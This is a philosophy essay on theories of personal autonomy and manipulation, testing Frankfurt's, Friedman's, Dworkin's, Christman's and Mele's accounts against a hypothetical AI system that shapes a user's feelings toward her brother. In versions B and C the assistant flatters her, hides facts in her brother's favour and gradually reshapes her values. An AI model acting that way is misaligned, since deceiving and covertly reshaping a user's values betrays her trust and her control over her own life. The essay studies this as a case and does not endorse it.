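In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt stopped relying on decisions and instead required that a person be satisfied with her endorsing desire. In a passage that Peeters quotes, he defines satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A satisfied person needn't believe that her condition is the best possible. She may even know that she could improve it without giving anything up, and have no interest in doing so.

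This ends the regress, because the absence of a wish to change isn't a further attitude that would need endorsement. But Rostbøll points out that a person with no interest in changing her desires sounds much like a wanton. Frankfurt anticipated this and required that her lack of interest come from understanding and evaluating her condition. Rostbøll doesn't see how she could evaluate it without taking a stance towards it. If she takes one, we can ask whether it is her own, and the regress starts again.

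The dilemma may be less tight than Rostbøll suggests. A person can look over her motives, find nothing that bothers her, and stop there, without forming a third-order volition. She still differs from a wanton, who never looks them over. But it isn't obvious why finding nothing that bothers her should give her endorsement much authority. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to Frankfurt, and argues that critics have often missed his aim of shifting attention to how people can avoid being passive in what they care about. Even on that reading, we would want to know whether a person's satisfaction came from her own activity or from something that happened to her.

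Satisfaction therefore doesn't answer the manipulation objection. Exhaustion, drugs and steady flattery can all remove a person's inclination to change. Rostbøll's example is a willing addict who believes that he takes the drug only because he really wants to, when in fact his approval has adapted to a craving he can't resist. Jon Elster gives a milder case of unconscious adaptation, the fable of the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. Rostbøll concludes that we need to know how a person came to be satisfied.

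He judges this by five conditions borrowed from Richard Double. A person must know her own mental states, be motivated to evaluate them critically, be skilled at gaining and using knowledge, be able to control her mental states, and be a single agent to whom the other four conditions apply. These conditions explain what is wrong with an addict who deceives himself or reasons badly. But most of them concern competence, and Maya could meet them even in version C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of manipulating someone's brain so that each of her endorsements is highly responsive to reasons.

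### Friedman's integration view

Friedman gave up the idea that the higher levels of a person's psychology should rule the lower ones. In a passage that Christman quotes in *Autonomy and Personal History*, she says that people achieve autonomy by integrating their motivations, their intermediate standards and values, and their highest principles. A persistent desire can count against a principle, just as a principle can correct a desire. The man whose family thought rest was lazy might notice that he is kinder to his children after a free Sunday, and start to doubt his family's rule instead of his desire to rest.

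This is the best reply to the authority objection, at least as Thalberg and Friedman understood it, because it doesn't assume that the reflective part of a person is the truer part. It also avoids the regress, since attitudes can support one another and none needs a higher-order attitude to endorse it. One can still ask why attitudes should belong to a person just because they fit together.

Full integration may also be too much to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people act out of character or against their long-term plans without losing control of themselves. It also covers the work of Diana Meyers, who argues that an account of authenticity has to allow for people whose class, gender, race and sexuality pull them in different directions. She adds that even a well-integrated self may need drastic revision.

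Christman replies to Friedman that a manipulator could produce the integration. Conditioning might leave a person with a coherent set of desires that came entirely from outside. Looking at her whole life wouldn't help, because severe enough brainwashing could keep her developing her life along the lines her brainwashers laid down, unless someone interfered.

Integration does make manipulation harder, since the manipulator has to change more. Suppose that in version C the assistant had taught Maya to put independence first but had left her pride in having helped bring up her brother. Her attitudes would then clash, and a test of integration could detect that. But if the assistant had removed that pride too, she would have done better on the test. The test therefore works best against clumsy or incomplete manipulation.

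### Procedural independence

Dworkin's early account addresses the manipulation objection directly by requiring procedural independence as well as identification. The identification must not itself result from manipulation or similar means. If what the assistant did in version C counts as manipulation, Maya's endorsement fails this condition, however wholehearted, satisfied and well integrated she is.

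Procedural independence also suggests a way to end the regress, since an endorsement may need an acceptable origin rather than a further endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most responses to the regress have taken this general form, for example by requiring that reflection be free of certain distorting factors or have an adequate causal history. Procedural independence does less to answer the authority objection, because a second-order desire that arose without manipulation is still one desire among others, and Watson could still ask why the person should care about it.

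Dworkin's account resembles Frankfurt's, but an added proviso makes it partly historical. Two people could have all the same present attitudes, as the paired agents in Alfred Mele's examples do, and only one of them could meet the condition, because they acquired those attitudes differently.

A condition on the history of an endorsement has to specify which histories disqualify it. All endorsements have outside causes, including parents, teachers, friends and the language a person speaks. If every such influence disqualified an endorsement, nobody would be autonomous. Brainwashing and hypnosis are obvious cases to exclude, but a list of examples doesn't settle whether to exclude flattery, selective facts or a strict religious upbringing.

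A list can also exclude too much. Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that for any process someone names as destroying autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes. The hypnosis changes her desires without persuading her of anything, but she chose it for her own reasons.

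Defining the disqualifying influences as those that interfere with a person's ability to govern herself would be circular, since procedural independence is supposed to help explain what governing oneself is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for historical conditions in general, arguing that it is very hard to separate the reasoning that gives people autonomy from the reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy.

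One way to avoid the circle is to disqualify influences that make a person less sensitive to reasons. This rules out indoctrination that leaves someone unable to question her beliefs. It may not rule out version C, in which Maya could still listen to a case for seeing her brother and weigh it by her new values.

Robert Young proposed another way in 1980, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she can learn how her upbringing produced it and still identify with it, or else get free of it if she would rather not have it. This needs no list, because the person judges the influence herself. Christman objects that the conditioning may have been so fierce that it controls whether she identifies with the desire even after she learns where it came from. His own test of non-alienation is similar to Young's but adds conditions meant to handle such cases.

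The choice of standard matters most for ordinary upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2003 Friedman considered a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman held that her choice can be autonomous if these beliefs reflect what she really cares about, though less so than the choice of someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Critics reply that norms absorbed through oppressive socialization can survive reflection and still not be the person's own. The woman lacks procedural independence if her upbringing worked much like manipulation, but she may have it if her upbringing was more like an ordinary education in her community's values. Dworkin's condition doesn't determine which comparison is right.

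### Unreliable and manufactured endorsements

An insincere or unstable endorsement may be a poor guide to where a person stands. People may say they are happy with a new habit because they would be embarrassed to admit otherwise. The jealous schoolboy may half believe that he wants to congratulate his rival. Someone else may sincerely approve of a change on Monday and regret it by Thursday. Frankfurt's later conditions help with these cases, since a person who keeps wavering isn't wholehearted, and a person who keeps trying to drop a habit isn't satisfied with it. One can also ask the person again in private, wait a few weeks, and watch what they do.

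In version C, Maya would pass all these checks. She means what she says, she will say it again next year, and she has stopped answering her brother's calls. But her endorsement gives the assistant's influence no independent support, because that influence produced the standard she judges it by. Her new values may still be good, and she might have reached them without the assistant.

Unstable endorsement can also follow honest influence. In version A, Maya might waver for months between her loyalty to her brother and what she has learned about him, even though the assistant treated her fairly throughout. A test that treats wavering as a sign of manipulation would wrongly flag those conversations, and one that treats steadiness as a sign of independence would miss the manipulation in version C. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what Maya valued before the six weeks began and what the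 assistant said to her during them.

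## Christman's historical test of non-alienation

John Christman's theory adds the history of an attitude to the test. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) set out the first version, and his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) revised it. One of his concerns was influences such as hypnosis and subliminal messages, which change what people want rather than stop them from doing what they want. On his view, whether an influence undermines autonomy depends mainly on how the person responds, or would respond, to the way her desire arose.

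### The 1991 conditions

The original test has three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not arise under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, or would not have.
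3. The self-reflection in the first condition is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

"Desire" here covers motives, values and any other favourable attitude. Christman left open whether the test also works for beliefs.

Attending to the development of a desire means noticing that it is forming and what is causing it. Suppose Tom moves in with a friend who runs every morning. After a month, Tom notices that he has begun to want to run too, realizes that the desire came from living with his friend, and lets it develop. He has attended to the process without resisting it. Many desires form unnoticed, so the condition also has a hypothetical half. If Tom never noticed the change, whether he meets the condition depends on whether he would have tried to stop it if he had. He might have tried if, for example, his friend had been dropping hints about his weight to get him to run.

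The second condition covers cases in which a person doesn't resist an influence because he is unable to object. A man under hypnosis, for example, may hear every word of the suggestion that gives him a new desire and not resist, because the hypnosis has disabled his ability to object. The condition is also Christman's answer to the regress objection, since it requires reflection to be free of certain influences without requiring a further endorsement.

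The minimal rationality in the third condition requires only that a person's beliefs not contradict one another in obvious ways and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. Her beliefs don't have to be true or well supported. Christman compares this with what Richard Brandt calls subjective, as opposed to objective, rationality. He chose not to require objective rationality because he thought autonomy should depend on the person's own point of view.

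Self-deception is a separate failing. A man who drinks with clients four nights a week may tell himself that he does it for the firm, while deliberately avoiding the question of whether the firm benefits. If he watches his taste for drink develop and doesn't resist it, his lack of resistance doesn't count, because he has avoided seeing what is going on. Christman accepts that many motives are hidden from people. He requires only that a person be able to bring the relevant motive to mind under normal conditions, and adds that if she needs therapy to do this, she needs it to be autonomous.

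As Christman worded it, the third condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Someone could therefore meet it even if they had since lost the ability to think clearly. According to Mele, Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

### Young's awareness test

Robert Young's test of 1980 also depends on how a person responds to the origins of her desire once she becomes aware of them. A lawyer might realize that she works so hard because her father was always afraid of being poor. She passes if she then makes the ambition her own or can let it go, and fails if she wants to be rid of it but can't be.

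Christman's 1991 test differs from Young's in avoiding the notion of identification and adding the conditions on reflection. It also differs in timing. Young's test concerns how the lawyer responds in her forties, after finding out about her father's influence, whereas Christman's concerns how she responded while that influence was shaping her, or would have responded if she had noticed it.

Christman thinks that severe conditioning can defeat Young's test. Suppose that a sect has trained a recruit for years to obey and has also taught him to think of the training as a gift. He later watches a complete recording of it, including the sleepless nights and the threats. He is now fully aware of how his desire to obey arose, and he identifies with it more warmly than before. Awareness doesn't help him, because the training also shaped his attitude toward the recording.

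The recruit could fail Christman's own test in two ways. He might have resisted the training if he had understood on his first day what it would do to him. If he would not have resisted, that may be because exhaustion and fear had inhibited his self-reflection. This reply works well for a sect that deprives its members of sleep, but less well for a gentler method that changes what people value and leaves their ability to reflect intact.

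### The 2009 conditions

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a chapter that came between the two versions, admits that his original formulation was too limited, because it concerned only whether the person accepted the process that formed her. The 2009 book contains a fuller list, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes. It concerns a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". She is autonomous relative to one of these if:

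1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. We suppose that she engages in sustained critical reflection on it, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it, which would mean feeling and judging that it can't be part of an acceptable life story organized by her "diachronic practical identity".
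5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection we are imagining.

The third condition is only the "if" clause of the fourth, so the list really contains two conditions of competence and one long condition of authenticity. Christman intends the whole list to be generally sufficient for autonomy, but he admits his account of competence is incomplete.

**Basic organizing values** are the elements of a personality that most pervasively guide what a person thinks about, chooses and does over time, such as a commitment to one's family. The same reasoning applies to smaller things, which Killmister illustrates in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* with a desire for a slice of cheesecake. Frankfurt and Dworkin would ask whether the person wants to have this desire, while Christman would ask how she would feel about it if she learned, for example, that a hypnotist had implanted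 it.

The first competence condition covers the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities someone needs to act on a value. For example, a man may care about being a good father but be too depressed to plan an outing with his children and carry it through. The second competence condition requires only a general ability to reflect, whether or not the person ever uses it on that value.

**Sustained reflection over a variety of conditions.** Schnieder (2012), in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption*, explains that the person has to reach the same result repeatedly in different circumstances. This requirement, which was not part of the 1991 test, is meant to ensure that the result expresses her settled character rather than a passing mood. A teacher who reflects on her vocation after a terrible lesson may want to renounce it, but that result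 doesn't count for much if she feels differently at the weekend and at the end of term.

According to Schnieder, Christman requires a person's account of how she came to have a value to be "minimally adequate". The account can be incomplete, but it must fit the accepted evidence and what people know about causes and effects. Suppose a man says he gave up meat out of concern for animals, but his letters from that year never mention animals and show that he did it to impress a girlfriend. His account isn't adequate, and his reflection has to start from a better one.

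Christman uses "alienation" for a strong reaction that combines a feeling with a judgement. According to his earlier chapter, a person alienated from a trait has negative feelings about it, is motivated by it only weakly or with conflict, and feels constricted by it as though by an external force. She also wants to reject it, change it as far as possible and resist its effects. Indifference, indecision and a cool judgement that one would be better off without the trait do not count as alienation.

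A person's **diachronic practical identity** is roughly the set of commitments and habits of thought from which she makes decisions and understands her own life. "Diachronic" means extending through time. She assesses one value at a time using the rest of this identity, so she never has to step outside all her values at once. An acceptable life story may contain sharp turns. A soldier who becomes a pacifist after a war can usually explain how the war led to his pacifism in a way that makes sense to him as part of his own life. He might not be able to accept a story in which he became a pacifist because someone drugged him.

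**Reflection-distorting factors.** Killmister quotes Christman's definition, which refers to factors that "we independently know effectively prevent minimal self-understanding". His examples include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education. The earlier chapter adds torture, intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas, and schooling that leaves her little opportunity to ask questions. "Independently" means that we must be able to recognize such a factor without first deciding that the person lacks autonomy. Otherwise the definition would be circular, as definitions of procedural independence threatened to be. But Killmister points out that Christman also mentions manipulation as a distorting factor without explaining what counts as manipulation.

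### From resisting the process to repudiating the trait

The 1991 test concerns a person's attitude to the process that formed a trait, whereas the 2009 test concerns her attitude to the trait itself, given what she knows about the process. Two of Christman's examples show the difference. A revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone else thinks his parents raised him too restrictively but accepts how he turned out. He counts as autonomous on the 2009 test, but he could have failed the 1991 test, since he might well have resisted the strictness if he had understood it at the time.

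The revision can also make the test harder to pass. Schnieder describes someone who freely decides to take a drug, becomes addicted, and later feels alienated from the craving but can't get rid of it. If she was thinking clearly and didn't resist while the craving was developing, she meets the 1991 conditions. She fails the 2009 conditions because she now repudiates the craving. Schnieder says Christman made this change partly in response to Mele, who had objected to assessing how a desire developed separately from the person's present attitude to it.

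Because the two tests judge different things, they also rely on the person's view at different times. The 1991 test relies on the person as she was while the desire was forming, since that is when she could have resisted. But people often understand an influence only years later, and children may be too young to understand it at all. For example, a seven-year-old who hates practising the piano would stop the lessons if she could, but at thirty she may love music and be glad that nobody let her give up. It seems wrong to say that her love of music isn't her own because she would have resisted the lessons at seven. The 2009 test avoids this result by relying on what she would think at thirty, but by that age the influence has had time to affect how she thinks.

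### From approval to the absence of repudiation

Christman's other departure is mainly from Frankfurt and the early Dworkin, who required people to identify with their desires. His 1991 wording already required only a lack of resistance, although he later described it as requiring a person to accept the process by which a desire formed. In his 2009 book, he explicitly replaces identification with the absence of alienation.

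His reason is that people can own traits they don't approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with responsibility, since we can rightly hold a person fully responsible for traits she doesn't fully approve of. The woman who has been impatient for forty years therefore passes Christman's test if she merely regrets her impatience. Christman thinks everyone has some inner conflict, and that "an attitude of ironic acceptance" towards it may even be healthy.

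But admitting to a trait isn't enough. The unwilling addict fails the test because he repudiates his craving and can't get rid of it. Christman therefore adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits from which she is alienated. She doesn't need to be able to alter the others, so a mother who couldn't stop loving her children if she tried may be fully autonomous in loving them.

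The new threshold leaves a wide range of cases between wholehearted approval and complete repudiation. Christman sometimes writes that a person must not be "deeply" alienated, and Quante complains that he never makes clear how deep the alienation has to be. This is a practical difficulty for a test of influence, because many people's feelings about a habit they have picked up fall in that range.

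### Whose judgement, and how much of it is hypothetical

The judge in the 2009 test is the actual person, with her current commitments, thinking under better conditions than usual. She is not an impartial observer or a wiser version of herself. She has to know how the attitude arose. Christman says the test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge, and he cites psychological research showing that people routinely mistake their own motives. He does list access to "minimally accurate information" among the requirements of competence, but this is far less than knowing every relevant fact.

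Christman's test requires people to actually have the competences for reflection, but the reflection itself can be hypothetical. On Dworkin's later view, by contrast, the capacity to question one's motives is enough. Suppose a man could reflect on his contempt for poor people but never does, and would be ashamed of it if he did. He meets Dworkin's condition because he has the capacity, but fails Christman's test because he would be ashamed. A woman who has never examined her life can pass Christman's test if she would find nothing to repudiate. *The Politics of Persons* allows for people who live by their commitments without conflict, since most commitments develop without much reflection. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this too lenient and thinks that autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

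Another reason Christman does not insist on actual reflection is that it can do damage. He imagines a woman who tells her long-time partner at breakfast that she has been thinking about the value of their relationship. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Reflection can also mislead. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. When he reflects on his feelings, he persuades himself that they are only a friend's concern for a relative. His jealousy and his cold sweats at the thought of losing her are better evidence of what he feels.

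These examples create a difficulty in applying the test, which requires predicting what a person would conclude under good conditions. Having her reflect could check the prediction, but reflecting may change her attitude, or she may describe it inaccurately. If nobody asks her, someone else has to make the prediction and may substitute their own reaction for hers.

### Maya under the 1991 test

In version A, the assistant gave Maya relevant facts on both sides. If she noticed after three weeks that she was cooling towards her brother, understood why, and carried on, her desire to stop seeing him meets the first condition. Nothing inhibited her reflection, so she passes the test, provided she wasn't deceiving herself.

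She would fail Christman's test if the story were slightly different. Suppose she never noticed her feelings changing, but would have ended the conversations if she had, because she didn't want to become someone who keeps a tally on her brother. The desire then doesn't count as hers, since she would have resisted, even though the assistant was honest throughout. Christman could reply that her resistance would have been self-deception, a refusal to look at unwelcome facts. That may be true of some people, but others might knowingly choose loyalty over learning the facts.

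For version B, the result depends on how much Maya would notice if she attended to the process. She would notice that the assistant was kind and often agreed with her, and she might enjoy that. If attending also means noticing that the assistant was leaving out facts in her brother's favour, she would almost certainly have objected. The second reading seems closer to the point of the test, since the omissions were a large part of what caused her desire, and on that reading version B fails the first condition. The other two conditions don't help much, because flattery doesn't usually prevent reflection, and her one-sided beliefs about her brother are consistent with one another.

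Version C also fails the test. At the start of the six weeks, Maya still put loyalty to her family first. If she had seen that the assistant was weakening this loyalty, she would have resisted, judging by values it hadn't yet altered. By the fifth week she might have welcomed the change, so the test needs a rule for cases in which the answer varies over time. The most natural rule is that a change fails if the person would have resisted it at any stage, but this could also rule out honest changes of heart. If Maya had come to value independence by talking to friends who had left difficult families, in the first week she might have resisted that as well.

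### Maya under the 2009 test

The 2009 test applies most directly to version C, which involves a basic value. It can also cover the other two versions if breaking with a brother is serious enough to count as one of Maya's basic commitments. It probably is, since she valued family so highly.

Version A passes more securely than before. When Maya looks back on the conversations now, she finds nothing in them that turns her against her decision, on good days or bad. She may be sad about the decision, and some days unsure of it, but neither sadness nor ambivalence is alienation. It no longer matters that she might have ended the conversations if she had seen where they were leading.

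For version B, Maya needs an adequate history of her desire to break with her brother. She probably thinks the assistant helped her see him clearly, but the transcripts contradict this. A better account would mention the flattery and the missing facts. It would be hard to tell her that the assistant left out the repaid loans without also telling her that her brother had repaid them, so learning about the process also corrects her belief about him. If she gives up that belief, she will judge that she has no reason to break with him. Any remaining hostility will probably feel to her like a product of the assistant's influence, and she will want to be rid of it. The desire therefore fails Christman's test, because she is alienated from it.

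But suppose the brother really did exploit her in other ways, unrelated to the loans. Maya learns everything about how the assistant influenced her, is angry about it, and still wants to stop seeing her brother. She is now like the man who resents his strict upbringing but keeps the character it gave him. The 2009 test counts her desire as her own, but the 1991 test doesn't, because she would have resisted the flattery and omissions while they were going on. The 2009 result seems better for deciding whether Maya should now act on her desire, and the 1991 result seems better for judging what the assistant did, since her good reasons for leaving her brother don't excuse its methods.

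The tests differ most over version C. When today's Maya learns that the assistant led her to put independence first, she may be grateful and feel no urge to repudiate that value, because she judges the history by the value it produced. The value could still conflict with her continuing practical identity. If she is still proud of having helped to bring up her brother, she may find it hard to tell a life story in which he was only a burden. Killmister makes a similar point in Christman's defence, that someone only partly indoctrinated can use her other beliefs and values to criticize what she has absorbed. If the assistant has changed Maya's other beliefs and values as well, or has given her a new story in which her family always held her back, she will probably pass Christman's test.

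The remaining condition excludes distorting factors. In his earlier chapter, Christman excludes factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result", and Maya's new values could do this. But people usually approve of the values they hold firmly, including people raised by loving and open-minded parents, so on this reading many ordinary upbringings would fail too. The narrower 2009 definition excludes only factors that prevent minimal self-understanding, and Maya may understand herself quite well, so version C passes. It would fail if what the assistant did counts as manipulation and manipulation always distorts reflection. The verdict would then depend more on how manipulation is defined than on anything Maya thinks.

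## Whether personal history matters

Under Christman's 2009 test, a person judges her history by her present values, which is why Maya can pass in version C. But Alfred Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that some histories deprive people of autonomy even if they are happy with the result, and that a theory based only on present attitudes can't explain why.

### Ann and Beth

In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who spends nearly all her time on philosophy and loves it. Beth, another philosopher, is just as talented but produces little, because she has thought about how to live and values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth overnight and erase every value that competes with it. Beth wakes with a passion for philosophy, reflects on it critically,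 and embraces it.

The argument runs as follows:

1. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth match in every present respect that a structural theory of autonomy takes into account.
2. Ann is autonomous with respect to her devotion to philosophy, but Beth is not.
3. If autonomy depended only on such present respects, two people who matched in all of them would be equally autonomous.
4. So autonomy depends on something else too.

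Mele concludes that this other factor is history, because the two women seem to differ only in how they acquired their values. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which rests on an intuition about the case.

A structural theorist could also dispute the first premise. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that victims of mind control can't critically examine their implanted attitudes. If so, Ann and Beth would differ in the present after all. Weimer replies that the brainwashers needn't damage this ability. They can make the new values so central to Beth that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom judges the values themselves. Ann probably treats her own central values the same way.

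### Bypassing

Mele argues that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. These include the abilities to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values after informed reflection. If the dean had argued that she should work harder, she could have used these abilities to accept or reject his argument. The brainwashers left the abilities intact but gave her no chance to use them.

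Mele does not think that bypassing always destroys autonomy. On his account, as Weimer and Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, report it, a person is compelled to have a value, and so does not hold it autonomously, if:

1. She acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to shed it.
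3. She did not arrange the bypassing.
4. She neither has nor ever had attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, apart from attitudes that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't ask for.

Someone is practically unable to shed a value if she could give it up only in circumstances that her psychology prevents her from bringing about and that won't arise by themselves. Under the other conditions, people whose new attitudes fit what they already wanted don't count as compelled. The smoker who hired a hypnotist arranged the bypassing herself, so she isn't compelled. If a friend had her hypnotised secretly, she still wouldn't be compelled if she had wanted to quit for years, because that wish supports her new dislike of cigarettes. Beth has no such support, since the brainwashers installed everything that now favours her new life.

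Mele's condition concerns what actually happened, whereas Christman's concerns how the person would react to learning about it. Pugh therefore calls Mele's account objective and Christman's subjective. Weimer denies that Christman's later theory is historical at all, because the reaction depends on the person's present psychology. Beth, for example, now has Ann's values, so she will react to learning that brainwashers gave her a love of philosophy as Ann would if she learned the same about herself. Ann might be horrified, or she might be glad. On Christman's test, whether Beth is autonomous may therefore depend on what Ann happens to think of brainwashing.

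Mele's account avoids this result, but it is harder to apply to Maya. In version C, the assistant changed her values through conversation. She was thinking throughout, so one could say that the assistant misled her instead of bypassing her capacities for reflection. She may also have had an earlier wish for independence, in which case she doesn't meet the fourth condition and doesn't count as compelled.

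In Version B, Maya's values stay the same, and the question is about her beliefs. *A Critique of Alfred R Mele’s Work on Autonomous Agents* (Das 2018) describes a separate set of conditions that Mele applies here. A person is psychologically autonomous if she has no compelled or coercively produced motives, her beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about everything that concerns her, and she deliberates reliably. Maya doesn't meet the second condition, because the assistant hid the repaid loans from her. But Mele offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so failing one doesn't show that she lacks autonomy.

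### Replies from structural theorists

Frankfurt would accept that Beth's values are her own. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that if a person wholeheartedly stands behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt's only other condition is that the desire be fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's psychology, and the brainwashers made sure that Beth's values were. But Frankfurt is writing about moral responsibility, as are many of the philosophers who have since discussed Mele's examples, and conclusions about responsibility don't necessarily apply to autonomy.

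Frankfurt might have a less stark reply. In a review of Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*, Wenzel suggests Frankfurt could say that a manipulated person doesn't really identify with what she does, because she isn't herself that day. Wenzel doesn't know whether Frankfurt would accept this reply. It would make identification depend on the past, which is most of what Mele argues for.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends Frankfurt's conclusion without relying on higher-order desires. He takes up a more sinister example of Mele's, in which covert manipulation makes Beth a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks that if this Beth maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably blame her. In his view, blame responds to the ill will people show in their actions, and Beth's ill will is real whether or not she helped make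 herself that way. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's 2019 book, also measures blame by the quality of a person's will. It allows that a sudden reversal of values may reduce blame, but tries to explain away the intuition that such a reversal removes all blame.

Pugh applies a similar view to autonomy itself. Suppose Beth develops a condition that will paralyse her unless she has brain surgery, which would probably lower her IQ by about five points. The old Beth would have accepted the loss to keep the use of her body, but the new Beth cares only about philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks that her refusal is clearly autonomous and that Mele's example raises a question about her moral responsibility instead. He relies on Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to someone if it expresses the ends she has adopted,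 but she is accountable for it only if she can deserve sanctions. Pugh suggests that autonomy may require only attributability.

The surgery case shows that a doctor shouldn't override Beth's refusal by appealing to values she no longer has. It less clearly shows that her current values are her own in the sense that interests Mele. A doctor might respect her refusal because she is competent and has to live with the outcome, and still think the dean took away her control over her life.

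Pugh also points out that everyone acquires some values in childhood, before being able to assess them, and that some of these values are impossible to shed later. Mele's conditions therefore seem to imply that most people are in Beth's position to some extent. One answer is that an influence can't bypass capacities that a small child doesn't yet have. But that would mean that the earlier the manipulation started, the easier it would be to manipulate people without depriving them of autonomy, which is an odd result.

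### Agents with no past

Another objection to historical theories involves an agent with no history, which David Zimmerman calls an "instant agent". Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. If Athena governs herself in her first moment, autonomy can't require a particular kind of past.

Athena may be impossible. Donald Davidson held that thoughts get their content partly from a person's past dealings with the world, so a being who appeared out of nowhere would have no thoughts and couldn't act. Mele therefore also imagines scientists who grow cloned human bodies that have never been conscious, then give one of them a copy of an actual adult's psychology, including apparent memories. This "minuteling" lives for at most a minute, which may be long enough to make a morally important decision.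 Its thoughts are copied from someone who had ordinary dealings with the world, so Davidson's objection doesn't apply. Mele takes no position on whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision. It is also debatable whether the minuteling is a new person or the original adult in a second place.

Mele proposes a negative historical condition, which requires only that certain things have not happened to a person. A positive condition would require her to have acted before, or to have formed her attitudes in a certain way. Beth fails the negative condition because she was brainwashed, while Athena satisfies it because nothing has happened to her yet.

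John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive condition on responsibility. A person must see herself as an agent and as a fair target of praise and blame, and she must have come to this view on appropriate evidence. Mele replies with the case of Phil, a kind man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change this belief overnight. In the morning, Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him this belief.

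A structural theorist can still ask why Beth's new values aren't her own if Athena's are, since neither woman formed them. The best answer is that Beth already had a life and values of her own, and the dean took those values away. If that is right, losing her old values matters at least as much as acquiring new ones.

### Mele's later cases

Mele's later cases put more emphasis on what the victim has lost. In *Manipulated Agents*, Sally has always been good and Chuck has always been bad. In the story One Bad Day, manipulators give Sally values like Chuck's, and she does something terrible. In One Good Day, they give Chuck values like Sally's, and he does something admirable. Mele thinks that Sally doesn't deserve blame and Chuck doesn't deserve praise, although they would if they had done the same things without being manipulated.

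From such cases he derives a condition under which a person is not responsible for an action:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
4. Because of the change, either she could not bring herself to do otherwise, or the only values that would have enabled her to do otherwise came from the manipulators and were radically unlike her old ones.

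The inability in the fourth clause is the kind Martin Luther supposedly expressed when he said he could do no other. His reason was working properly, but he saw so clearly what he had to do that he could not choose anything else.

Mele's condition is very narrow and doesn't apply to version C. Maya's values changed over six weeks, not suddenly, and she had felt passing resentments towards her brother before, so her old values did not rule out every wish to avoid him. The assistant's influence could still be manipulative, because Mele doesn't claim to cover every case of manipulation.

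De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, points out a larger gap with the case of Matt, who has spent years making himself a good father but still has some selfish values. Scientists erase his parental values while he sleeps and add nothing. The next day he takes out a loan to buy a new car instead of paying his daughter's college fees. Matt seems no more responsible than someone with implanted values, but he acts on desires he always had. De Marco proposes that historical theories also consider whether bypassing a person's capacities changed the strength of their motives relative to earlier attitudes that would have competed with them in that decision. This matters for version C because the assistant may only have worn down Maya's loyalty until an old wish for independence prevailed. If that bypassed her capacities, the fact that the wish was old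 shouldn't settle the matter.

More recently, philosophers have tested the historical view on people whose character someone else shaped early on. Michael McKenna argues that children's first values are a matter of luck anyway, so how children got those values makes no difference to whether they are slightly responsible for their first moral choices. In his 2025 paper, Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a nice little boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. If manipulators gave Mickey a rascal's values overnight and he was cruel to a playmate in the morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey had a little control over his old values, because he had already learned from some consequences of his behaviour.

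Ernie's case is harder. A goddess-like being called Diana creates him as a zygote so that he will commit a certain crime thirty years later. He grows up normally, and nobody interferes with him again. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that theories based on bypassing don't seem able to explain why Ernie would lack full responsibility, since nothing ever bypassed his capacities. These theories do have the advantage of applying when an accident or a disease changes someone's values, because they don't require a manipulator. Mele remains undecided about Ernie. He still thinks his own negative condition is enough to refute purely structural theories of responsibility, and he sees no plausible positive condition that would add much to it.

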